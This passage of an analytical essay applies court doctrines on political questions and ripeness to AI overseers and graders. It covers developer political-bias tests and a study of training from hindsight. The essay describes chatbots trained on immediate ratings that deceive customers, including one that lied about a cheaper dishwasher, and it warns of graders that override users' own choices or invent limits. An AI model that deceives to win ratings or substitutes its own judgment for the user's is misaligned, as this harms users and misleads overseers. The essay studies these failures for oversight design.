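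*Rucho* itself does poorly on the third step. Several courts had applied much the same rule to maps in different states and had used it to identify gerrymanders by both parties. The majority's remaining argument is that the rule had no source in the Constitution, so judges would have been choosing it themselves. That objection is about who may choose a rule, not whether a workable one exists.

Nobody can prove that a standard will never emerge. In 1986 no court could have compared North Carolina's map with 24,518 others. An overseer that refuses to score cases for lack of a standard should therefore keep those cases and the raters' reasons, so that anyone who later proposes a standard can test it on them.

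## Does the decision belong to someone else?

Sometimes a judge has a workable standard but refuses to apply it because the law gives the decision to another body. AI graders often face the same problem. An LLM judge could probably tell which of two career plans is more likely to succeed, but the person who has to live with the choice may care more about something else.

### The Senate's sole power

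Walter Nixon was the chief judge of a federal trial court in Mississippi. A jury convicted him of lying to a grand jury, but he refused to resign, so he kept drawing his judge's salary in prison. In 1989 the House of Representatives impeached him, or charged him with misconduct, and the Senate had to try him. Under the Senate's rules, a committee heard the evidence. Over four days it heard ten witnesses, including Nixon, and it gave the full Senate a complete transcript. The full Senate then heard arguments from both sides and a personal appeal from Nixon, and convicted him by more than the required two-thirds.

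The Constitution gives the Senate "the sole Power to try all Impeachments". Walter Nixon, a federal judge whom the Senate had removed from office, sued, arguing that senators who had only read a transcript of the evidence had not tried him. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to decide whether he was right. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six justices, reasoned that if a court could review how the Senate tried somebody, the Senate would not hold the power alone. He also found "try" too imprecise to serve as a standard. The same clause sets three exact requirements: senators must take an oath, two-thirds of them must vote to convict, and the Chief Justice must preside when the President is on trial. Rehnquist inferred that the framers had not meant "try" to add another.

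He also worried about judges ruling on their own removal. Impeachment is the legislature's only check on the courts, so judges who reviewed impeachments would be supervising a check on themselves. An AI model that graded proposals for replacing AI graders would have the same conflict of interest. That would be a good reason to give the job to someone else, even if the model graded well.

All nine justices agreed that Nixon should lose, but three did not join Rehnquist's opinion. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wanted to decide the question and would have ruled that the Senate had tried Nixon properly. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had conceded that on his theory the Senate could convict an official without any procedure, merely by agreeing that he was "a bad guy". White didn't want to announce a power that broad. He pointed out that the Constitution also gives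 Congress "all" legislative powers, yet courts still review whether Congress has stayed within them, so a body can hold a power exclusively without having the final say on its limits.

Justice David Souter agreed that the courts should stay out, but he thought they might well have to step in if, for example, the Senate convicted somebody on a coin toss. White objected that Souter could tell this case from a coin toss only by looking at what the Senate had done and finding it adequate, which is effectively a ruling on the merits. White was right, but a quick look is enough to rule out a coin toss, whereas deciding whether a committee may hear the witnesses requires a theory of what a trial is. An AI overseer that leaves a decision to its owner should likewise keep checking for procedures as arbitrary as a coin toss.

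### Limits on another body's power

Adam Clayton Powell Jr. won election to the House of Representatives from New York in November 1966, but the House refused to seat him over accusations that he had misused public money. The Constitution makes the House the judge of its members' qualifications, but it also lists those qualifications: a member must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state they represent. Nobody disputed that Powell met all three. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by eight votes to one in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969). It held that Congress is "limited to the standing qualifications expressly prescribed by the Constitution", so the House could judge whether Powell met the three requirements but could not add a requirement of good character.

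Rehnquist later used this difference to explain why Powell won and Nixon lost. In Powell's case a separate clause fixed the limit, so the Court could enforce it without taking over the House's job. Nixon could point only to the word "try". An AI overseer can be in the same position as the Court in Powell's case more often than it might seem. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors decide which patients an AI scheduling system should put first, but forbids them to consider who can pay. The overseer can enforce that ban without ranking the patients itself.

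Courts can also find a legal question inside a dispute that looks entirely political. Menachem Zivotofsky, an American citizen, was born in Jerusalem in 2002, just after Congress passed a law letting citizens born there have "Israel" listed on their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused to list it because its policy was to take no position on the status of Jerusalem. The lower courts dismissed his family's case because they thought they would have to settle that status themselves. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that they had misunderstood the question. The family was asking whether the passport law was valid, which depended on the powers of Congress and the President, and courts regularly rule on those powers.

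The Court sent the case back for a decision. When it returned three years later, the justices struck the law down because only the President may recognise foreign states and their territory. Hearing the case therefore protected the President's authority. It also produced a ruling that binds Congress, which refusing to hear the case would not have done.

A grader can often divide its task the same way. If a user asks for a leaflet in favour of a higher minimum wage, the grader can check whether the leaflet gives the current wage correctly, describes any research fairly and makes the case the user asked for, without deciding whether the wage should rise.

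### The suspension of Parliament

In August 2019 Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament, which means ending its session so that neither house can sit until the next session opens. Prorogation is routine and usually lasts less than ten days, but this one would last about five weeks and end little more than two weeks before the United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union on 31 October. Gina Miller, a campaigner, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful.

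In *Miller, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister* (2019), three of England's most senior judges, sitting in the High Court of England and Wales, refused to rule on the prime minister's advice to prorogue Parliament. They held that the advice was political, by which they chiefly meant that they had no legal standard for judging it. No law fixes the time between sessions, and Parliament had stayed prorogued for nearly three months in 1930. In 1948 a government had arranged a very short session to get a bill past the House of Lords sooner. The judges also doubted that they could measure how much time Parliament needed to hold ministers to account, since it had just taken less than a week to pass a law against leaving the EU without a deal. Miller's lawyer raised the prospect of a government that dispensed with Parliament for very long periods, but the judges declined to reason from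 extreme examples.

The UK Supreme Court (2019) distinguished the limits of a power from its use within those limits. Courts always decide how far a power extends, because that is a question of law, but whether a minister's use of it is open to challenge may depend on the subject. The power to prorogue Parliament had to have a limit, because otherwise a prime minister could stop Parliament from making laws for as long as he liked, and Parliament would no longer be sovereign. The justices held that prorogation is unlawful if it prevents Parliament from doing its constitutional work "without reasonable justification" and the effect is serious enough for a court to intervene.

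The justices then applied this test. The prorogation removed five of the eight weeks between the end of the summer break and the day of departure. The government explained in its papers why it wanted a new session, but not why it needed five weeks to prepare for one. John Major, a former prime minister, gave unchallenged evidence that the preparation typically takes four to six days. The justices therefore ruled against Johnson without setting a maximum length for a prorogation or deciding his motive, and Parliament sat again the next day.

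The High Court had worried that nobody could measure how long is too long. The justices avoided this problem by comparing an extreme case with normal practice and asking the government for a reason, much as Justice Kagan had done in the gerrymandering case three months earlier.

The judges also rejected the argument that Johnson answered only to Parliament. He had prorogued Parliament, so it could not question him until it returned, and by then he might already have got what he wanted.

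But the distinction between limits and use is open to abuse, because almost any complaint about how somebody used a power can be reworded as a complaint that they exceeded it. The High Court objected that Miller's broad idea of parliamentary sovereignty was new and would give judges a power over the government that they had never had. ObiterJ (2019), a law blog, noted that every judge in the courts involved who found Johnson's advice justiciable also found it unlawful. This is what one would expect if some of them had worked backwards from the result, though it doesn't prove that any did.

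An AI overseer could abuse the distinction more easily. It might accept that a user may choose her own career "within the limits of good sense", but then mark down every plan it disliked. In *Powell* the limit was written in the Constitution, and in *Miller* it at least came from the same constitution that gave the prime minister his power. The limits an overseer applies should likewise come from the law, from the user's instructions or from rules that somebody with authority wrote beforehand.

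### Decisions that have an owner

A decision most clearly belongs to the user when it is about her own life. Suppose she has decided to leave a secure job and open a bakery, and she asks an AI model for a plan. One answer gives her a good plan, and another tries to talk her out of it. A grader that prefers the second because bakeries often fail has made her decision for her, and if the grade goes into training, the model will learn to do the same to other users. The grader can still fail a plan that leaves out the rent or hides the risk of losing her savings, because she needs those facts to decide properly.

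An overseer assessing a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, has to separate how likely the harm is from how much risk to accept. Release reviews tend to combine the two questions. An evaluator may be the best person to judge the likelihood, which depends on evidence. But how much risk to accept is a decision on behalf of everyone who might be harmed, and technical skill doesn't give an evaluator the authority to make it. Caputo lists critical risk thresholds among the matters that society might reserve for humans. In practice, AI companies have mostly written such thresholds themselves.

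British judges have long treated military decisions as belonging to the government. An appeal judge, in a passage the High Court quoted in *Miller*, put making war and mobilising the armed forces at the top of a scale of matters that courts will not review. He put refusing a passport in quite a different category because it affects one person's right to travel. An overseer of a military AI system could follow the same scale. It would not score whether a campaign is wise, but it could check whether the system identified a vehicle correctly and stayed within its orders. The 2026 rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon show that there is a dispute over who may set the limits of those orders.

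No single person or body can tell a developer the right answer to a contested political question. Citizens make up their own minds about abortion or immigration, and elections settle what the state does. Developers still score how their models talk about these questions, and under rules from December 2025, US agencies may ask to see such scores when they buy a language model.

### How developers score political neutrality

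Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built on pairs of prompts. Each pair makes a request about the same topic from two opposing sides, for instance for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

- even-handedness, meaning that both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
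- opposing perspectives, meaning that the answer acknowledges the other side;
- refusals, meaning that the model declines to help.

On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The comparison is imperfect because some models ran with their usual standing instructions and others without. Anthropic made the test and used its own model as the grader, but two competitors still scored slightly higher than its models, so the test doesn't simply favour Anthropic.

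OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of the company's models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. The company wrote five versions of the question on each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One of its models graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and declining to engage without good reason. The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. The models' answers were less neutral on strongly charged liberal questions than on strongly charged conservative ones.

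Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness compares how a model treats two sides, so it can't detect an error that affects both equally. A model that invented a study for each essay might do well on it. The measure could also penalize honesty, because the grader looks for evidence of "similar" strength even when one side's evidence really is stronger. Anthropic also asks Claude to be accurate, but it scores even-handedness separately, and a developer who trained on that score alone would be training the model to make weak cases look strong.

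The graders also apply different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The two graders still agreed 92 per cent of the time in the main study, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic presents the models' consistency as a strength, but the models were following one company's rubric, and some of the humans may have had different, reasonable ideas of fairness.

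### Who chose the standard?

In both cases the developer set the standard. OpenAI built its rubric around its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Its staff wrote sample answers to illustrate those standards, and even these did not score zero for bias. Either the samples are slightly biased or the rubric penalises something other than bias, and no outside authority can settle which. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, so somebody at the company has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. These sessions may well have improved the standard, but the participants could only advise.

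Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It also trains Claude on its own ideas of balance, by rewarding answers that are closer to a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid pushing people to challenge their own perspectives. Many people would like an AI system to behave this way, but a teacher who thinks that students learn by defending their opinions would not. The second trait reflects a view of what a good conversation is for, and users have no obvious way to know that Anthropic trained Claude to have that trait.

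A developer could instead ask users to judge whether a model is biased, which leaves the decision to the people it belongs to. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. But perceived bias is different from actual bias, since people may see a slant in a true statement that their opponents like to repeat.

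President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, but names no dogma of the right. Americans disagree about DEI largely along party lines, so by naming it as the example of bias, the order takes a side in a dispute on which it requires models to be neutral.

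Trump was more careful about authority than about neutrality in the order. He based it on the government's role as a buyer and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The government may choose what it buys, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide for everybody else what counts as ideology. Still, a developer that sells one model to both agencies and the public may end up applying the government's standard to both. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its neutrality test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

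*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, required agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models, though his version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts, and how it ran them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules do not bind national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget director extends them.

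So the government has claimed the decision about what it buys but left much of the measuring to the companies it buys from. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, criticises this arrangement in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) and wants independent evaluation. She also objects that agencies kept using xAI's Grok after her group and others had sent the budget office examples of answers they considered biased and false. If the examples are accurate, the standard is mostly not being enforced.

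### Scoring a political answer, or leaving it alone

An overseer that scores political answers imposes its own idea of balance, and the effect can be large because rewarding "balanced" answers shapes every conversation the model has about politics. That includes conversations with people who never asked where the balance came from, whereas newspaper readers chose their paper and can usually recognise its editorial line.

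But if the overseer abstains, the model keeps whatever slant it acquired from its training text, its other rewards and its standing instructions, all of which the developer chose or accepted. Without a test like Anthropic's, few people would know that one model gave the two sides such unequal help. Abstaining on principle would also protect the developer from evidence that could embarrass it. Tennessee voters faced a similar problem before *Baker*, when judges left the electoral map to the legislators who had drawn it.

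An overseer can avoid both problems by checking how a model treats people and leaving its conclusions alone. Supporters of both sides could agree to check whether a model helps a conservative as diligently as a liberal, mocks either of them, or volunteers its opinions. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether its answer is in the middle, because the middle depends on who is arguing and when. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that the side "would recognize and support", and the side's own supporters are the obvious people to grade that. If opponents of abortion read the case against it and supporters read the case for it, the overseer can collect their verdicts without having an opinion about abortion. It would still have to check the facts separately, since people may like a case that is false.

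Another useful idea in Trump's order is disclosure. The order allows ideological judgments that a user asks for or can readily find out about, and a vendor can meet the transparency requirement by publishing its standing instructions or specifications. This leaves the choice with users if they read what the vendor publishes, but few will. Disclosure therefore works better for an agency with a purchasing department than for someone asking a chatbot how to vote.

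### A test for refusing on grounds of authority

An overseer has good grounds to leave a decision to somebody else if it can answer yes to all of these questions.

1. **Is there a named owner?** The overseer should be able to identify the person or body and where its authority comes from. In *Nixon* it was the Senate, under a clause of the Constitution. "Society" is too vague, because nobody can send it a question.
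2. **Is the owner able to decide?** The owner has to know that there is a choice to make, and have the information, the time and the power to make it before the AI system acts. Parliament could not have checked Johnson while he was keeping it shut.
3. **Are there limits that the overseer can still check?** They should come from a source other than the overseer's own view of a good decision, as in *Powell*.

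If nobody owns the decision, the overseer can't refuse on the ground that it belongs to someone else, although it may still lack a standard for scoring it. If someone owns the decision but cannot make it, the overseer should first try to put the choice to them. A grader could, for example, reward a model for asking the user which kind of condolence letter the family wants. If the overseer can't check any limits on the owner's decision, refusing to score it gives the owner the kind of power that worried White, the power to convict somebody for being a bad guy.

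| Decision | Owner | Is the owner able to decide? | What the overseer can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a bakery | The user | Yes, if the answer includes the costs and risks | Accuracy, omissions, legality |
| What to think about abortion | Each citizen | Yes, if the model presents the arguments fairly | Facts, equal help, unrequested opinions |
| Whether to use an AI system in a war | The government | Usually, though often in secret | Whether the system obeyed its orders and the law |
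| How much catastrophic risk to accept | The public, through its government | Not if the government has set no threshold | Whether the evidence supports the developer's estimate |

Catastrophic risk is the hardest case in the table. Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a model if the risk of a certain disaster is below a threshold the company chose, and no public body has set one. If an outside evaluator declines to comment because the decision belongs to the public, the company will release the model under its own threshold without any public decision. The evaluator should instead score the evidence for the company's risk estimate and fail the estimate if the tests are too weak. It should also state in its verdict that the company chose the threshold, and decline to call the risk acceptable.

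## Is it too early to judge?

A court can refuse a case because it was brought too early, even when the court has a standard and the authority to apply it. An AI overseer faces the same problem when it rates advice, a plan or a prediction before anyone knows how it turned out. Judges can tell the parties to come back later, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers usually has to pick one within minutes.

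### Two rules on the same day

In 1962 Congress required makers of prescription drugs to print a drug's established name as well as its brand name, so that doctors and patients could see that cheaper versions of the same drug existed. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then ordered companies to print the established name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the government had tried to enforce the order. They argued that Congress had never authorised the "every time" requirement.

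In *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner*, Justice John Marshall Harlan (1967) held that the courts could hear the drug makers' challenge at once. He wrote that the ripeness doctrine keeps courts out of "abstract disagreements over administrative policies" and protects agencies from interference before they have made a decision. Both parts of the test, fitness for decision and the hardship of waiting, favoured the drug makers.

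The issue was fit for a court to decide because both sides agreed that it depended on what Congress had meant, and the Commissioner had finished work on the order. The hardship was also clear, since the companies had to either obey, which meant destroying printed stock and buying new type, or carry on and risk criminal penalties in a business that depends on public trust. The government objected that early lawsuits would slow enforcement. Harlan thought this one would speed it up, because a ruling for the government would bind most of the industry and a ruling against it would let the agency fix its rule sooner. He added that filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the rule.

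On the same day, Harlan (1967), in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, refused to decide a challenge by a group of cosmetics makers. The rule they challenged let the Commissioner stop certifying a company's colour additives if the company refused to let inspectors see its factories, processes and formulae. The companies argued, much as the drug makers had, that Congress had never given the agency this power. Harlan accepted that this was a legal question and that the rule was final. But he wrote that "we have no idea whether or when such an inspection will be ordered", or what reasons the Commissioner would give. Whether the rule was justified depended partly on the agency's enforcement problems and on how it would protect trade secrets, and both would be clearer after an actual inspection. Until then, the companies did not have to do anything. A company that refused an inspection would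 at most lose its certification temporarily, and it could promptly challenge that loss.

So the same kind of legal question was ripe in one case and unripe in the other. In the drug makers' case, waiting would have been expensive and taught the judges nothing. In the cosmetics makers' case, the judges could have learned something useful by waiting, with almost no harm from the delay. The Court also assessed each rule separately, letting the cosmetics makers go ahead with their challenge to other colour-additive rules, which affected their daily business immediately.

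### Both too late and too early

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. New York* (2020) concerned a plan to exclude immigrants without lawful status from the population figures used to divide House seats among the states. President Trump announced it in July 2020, during the census. Several states, cities and groups sued, and a trial court accepted their argument that the announcement was frightening immigrants out of answering the census. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the count had finished, and the challengers conceded that this harm was over.

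They turned to a second harm, the loss of House seats and federal money, and six justices held that it was too early to judge. The plan applied only "to the extent feasible", and nobody knew how many people the government could identify in its records. Everyone agreed that the government could not exclude all of the estimated 10.5 million people, but the only evidence about lost seats was based on excluding them all.

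Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the report to the President was due in two weeks. The government still intended to exclude as many people as it could. The President had suggested in his memorandum that one state, evidently California, might lose two or three seats. Breyer thought waiting risked "needless and costly delays".

The government didn't produce the figures before Trump left office, and President Biden revoked the plan on his first day, so the Court never had to answer the question. The majority couldn't have known this would happen, even though it makes the refusal look wise. If the figures had arrived on time, the states would have been fighting over their seats while trying to draw districts for them.

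### When "too early" becomes "too late"

Connecticut's ban on contraceptives shows the doctrine at its worst. The challengers in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961) included a couple whose three babies had all died soon after birth, a woman whose last pregnancy had left her partly paralysed, and their doctor, Lee Buxton. Justice Frankfurter, writing for four justices, saw no real threat of prosecution, because the state had rarely prosecuted anyone and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Justice Brennan supplied the fifth vote to dismiss because he thought the real dispute was about whether birth-control clinics could open.

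But the clinics had stayed shut because of that one prosecution, so the lack of further cases showed that the threat worked. A few months after *Poe*, Buxton opened a clinic in New Haven with Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood organisation. The Supreme Court ruled only after the police had arrested them and a court had fined each of them $100. It struck down the ban in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965). Two people had to commit a crime to get a ruling, and women who depended on clinics went without them for another four years. Harlan had dissented in *Poe*, and when he wrote *Abbott* six years after it, he made sure the drug companies could challenge the rule without breaking it first.

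A dispute can also end before any court has time to decide it. A pregnancy is shorter than most appeals, so a strict mootness rule could keep courts from ever ruling on a law about pregnancy. American courts make an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The exception usually requires that such disputes be too short for a court to finish deciding, and that the same person can reasonably expect to face the problem again. The law school applicant whose case became moot couldn't use the exception, because he would never apply to law school again.

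AI evaluators could adopt a similar exception. Suppose an outside group spends four months testing a model for a dangerous fault, and the developer replaces the model in the third month. Any finding will then concern a model that nobody can use. But the developer will probably train the next model in much the same way, and that one won't last long enough for a full test either, so the group should finish the test and publish the results.

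### Doubts about waiting

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the justices questioned whether courts may ever use *Abbott*'s two factors to refuse a case. Ohio had made it a crime to tell certain lies about candidates. An anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion", and he complained to the state elections commission 29 days before the 2010 election. A panel found probable cause against the group. Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew his complaint. When the group challenged the law, an appeals court found it speculative that anyone would file another complaint against the group, partly because Driehaus had gone to Africa with the Peace Corps.

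The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Anyone could file a complaint, the commission handled 20 to 80 of them a year, and each one could tie up a speaker in the last days of a campaign. The justices held that this threat, backed by possible prosecution, was enough of an injury for the group to sue. Ohio's side argued that the case was still unripe on "prudential" grounds, which judges adopt as a matter of good sense and not because the Constitution requires them. The justices replied that dismissing a case on such grounds was "in some tension" with a federal court's duty to decide the cases within its power. They didn't settle whether courts can still do so, because the case easily passed both of *Abbott*'s factors.

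The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of when a case is ripe in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on 29 April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor records from an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. A federal trial court found the centre's constitutional claims unripe because the subpoena had no force until a state court ordered the centre to comply (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). The attorney general relied on a rule from land disputes that an owner can't sue until the local authority has committed to a position. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the attorney general "committed to a position" when he issued the subpoena. *SCOTUS Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion* (2026) reports that it didn't matter that he might later narrow his demands or fail to get a court order. The centre was already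 suffering the injury and would continue to suffer it as long as the demand stood.

If the centre had waited, it might have lost the chance to bring its case in federal court. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap*, argues that going through the state courts first would almost certainly have barred federal review afterwards. If that is right, the claim would have gone from too early to too late without a federal court ever being able to hear it. People who understand the doctrine can create this situation on purpose, as Texas did in 2021 with an abortion law designed to avoid early review.

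An AI overseer has no constitutional duty to decide, but it can abuse "too early" just as easily, since almost any hard question would be easier with more information. A simple check is to make it name the fact it is waiting for and say when it expects to learn it. Harlan could name what he was waiting for, which was an actual inspection and the Commissioner's reasons for it. An overseer that can't name such a fact probably has another reason for refusing, such as the lack of a standard, and should give that reason instead.

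### Why early ratings reward optimism

Training an AI on early ratings can teach it to mislead people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people what to buy. The quality of this advice depends on what happens after the customer acts on it. A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict that outcome, largely from what the chatbot has just told her. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the chatbot both for giving better advice and for making her too hopeful.

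The researchers express the difference with two averages. U(s) is how well things go for the customer if the world is in state s, such as one where the television she chose really has the screen she wanted.

Rating before the outcome: average of U(s), with s drawn from what the customer believes after the chat

Rating after a simulated outcome: average of U(s), with s drawn from a separate model's picture of the world

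The customer's preferences and choices are the same in both, and only the source of the beliefs changes. The separate model, which the researchers call a world model, may still be wrong about the world, but it does not see the conversation, so the chatbot's sales talk can't bias its predictions toward optimism.

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model then simulates the result, and the evaluator learns about it before giving feedback. In the "partial" version, the evaluator learns only limited facts, such as whether the item met the customer's needs, while in the "oracle" version it gets the full set of information.

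The researchers tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each conversation the chatbot advised on three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see every feature. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could choose one option or none. The chatbots were two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and set aside another 1,200 examples for testing.

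They scored the real value of the advice, which they call true utility, by a fixed rule:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if she bought something that failed her requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price she paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another one costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77.

Under ordinary training, Llama-2-7B's ratings in the shopping task rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. For an average that low, at least 71 per cent of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, even though they rated the service highly. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was +0.18. Even when the researchers used the same small model to simulate outcomes, utility reached +0.12, which supports their claim that an inaccurate simulation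 can still help.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each went through one shopping scenario. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each person rated the chatbot on a five-point scale before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

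| The chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have lacked the same information. For the first chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's satisfaction at the end of the chat and how well they had done.

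The damage also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

### What the simulation can miss

The models are small and old, and the tasks are narrow. AI models supplied all the training feedback. The researchers checked the simulated customer against people in only ten scenarios. It matched the majority's preference in all ten and people's actions 95 per cent of the time. The 200 human shoppers spent a few minutes on an imaginary purchase, with answers that the researchers had generated in advance.

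A bigger limit is that the shopping task hardly involves the future. Whether the television has 8K resolution is already recorded in a table when the customer chooses, so "hindsight" here mostly means revealing a hidden fact. The results are a good reason to reveal hidden facts to raters, but they are weaker evidence that a model can usefully simulate what will happen to somebody's savings or career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

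The paper's own failure case shows how a chatbot can adapt to partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and the other for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 machine met her requirement. She bought it and had no reason to complain, because it had adjustable racks and partial hindsight never showed her the cheaper machine. Training had removed the lie that the evaluator would discover, but the chatbot still lied about the cheaper alternative.

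The chatbot can't change the world model's predictions, but it may be able to exploit the method more subtly, by steering the customer towards choices that the world model overrates. If the world model overestimates the returns on gold, a chatbot that recommends gold will do well in training without deceiving anybody. A stronger chatbot would probably find more of these errors, so a developer has to keep checking the world model's predictions against real outcomes.

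### One piece of advice, scored at three times

Suppose a user has $50,000, needs all of it for a house deposit in two years, and asks an AI model where to put it. Answer A recommends a savings account, which will grow to about $54,000. Answer B recommends shares in one fast-growing company. Assume the shares have a 60 per cent chance of being worth $70,000 in two years and a 40 per cent chance of being worth $35,000.

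| When the rater scores | What the rater sees | Which answer is likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Two pieces of advice | B, if it sounds confident |
| After one simulated outcome | Usually $70,000 against $54,000 | B, six times in ten |
| After the whole range of simulated outcomes | A 40% chance of losing the deposit | A |
| After two years | What the shares actually did | Whichever answer was lucky |

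The rater has to see the range of possible outcomes, because showing each rater a single simulated outcome doesn't solve the problem. Over many comparisons B wins 60 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns to give it a reward about 0.4 higher than A's. The comparisons record how often an answer wins but not how badly it loses, and when B loses here, people lose their houses.

Real outcomes are less useful for judging advice than they seem. A developer could wait two years and collect results from a thousand users, but all the results would come from the same two years in the same market. If the shares rose, all thousand users would report that reckless advice had worked. The developer would probably also have replaced the model by then. Career advice is even harder to judge, because a user who leaves law for teaching never finds out how she would have done if she had stayed.

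A grader can already check whether the answer asked when the user needs the money, stated the risk and got its facts right. It should score the recommendation itself only once it has a range of simulated outcomes. Real outcomes are most valuable for testing the simulator. If it gave a 40 per cent chance of a large loss in many cases, across different companies and years, large losses should have followed in about 40 per cent of them.

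### Weighing delay against harm

*Abbott* tells a judge to consider fitness and hardship but not how to trade one against the other. For an overseer, the comparison can be put roughly as a formula. It should wait if

(chance of a wrong verdict now − chance of a wrong verdict later) × cost of a wrong verdict > harm done by waiting

Suppose a grader reviewing a plan for a large experiment estimates that it has a 40 per cent chance of judging the plan wrongly today, and a 10 per cent chance after a one-week pilot. If a wrong verdict would waste $100,000 of computing time, the pilot is worth up to $30,000. The grader should wait if a week's delay costs $5,000, but judge now if it costs $50,000.

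These numbers will usually be guesses, but often one side is so small that a rough guess is enough. In *Abbott* the left side was close to zero, because no later event could change what Congress had meant. In *Toilet Goods* the right side was close to zero. In *Poe*, Frankfurter underestimated the right side because he counted prosecutions and overlooked the clinics that never opened. Simulation is attractive because it makes a wrong verdict now less likely without requiring a wait.

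The formula also applies only if a later verdict can still do some good. A late reward often can, because it teaches the next version of a model what to avoid. But a late decision to block an action is useless if the AI agent has already acted and nobody can undo it. The overseer gains nothing by waiting in such cases, so it has to judge early, even if it judges badly.

Suppose an agent requests permission to delete a folder. The monitor estimates a 5 per cent chance that the folder holds the only copy of records worth $1 million. Checking would take an hour and cost $200. Allowing the deletion carries an expected loss of $50,000, so the monitor should block it for now, even though the deletion is probably harmless. A temporary block is still a score, because it stops the agent, but the monitor can reverse it in an hour. In *Abbott*, Harlan likewise separated the decision to hear the case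 early from the decision whether to suspend the rule in the meantime.

Sometimes blocking an action is irreversible too. If intruders are copying a hospital's records and an agent proposes to shut down the network, an hour's delay may let them finish, while an immediate shutdown may cut off equipment that patients need. Either choice may do harm that can't be undone. The overseer should ask a person who can answer within minutes, and if nobody can, it should make whichever choice it expects to do less harm.

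## Would scoring damage the thing being scored?

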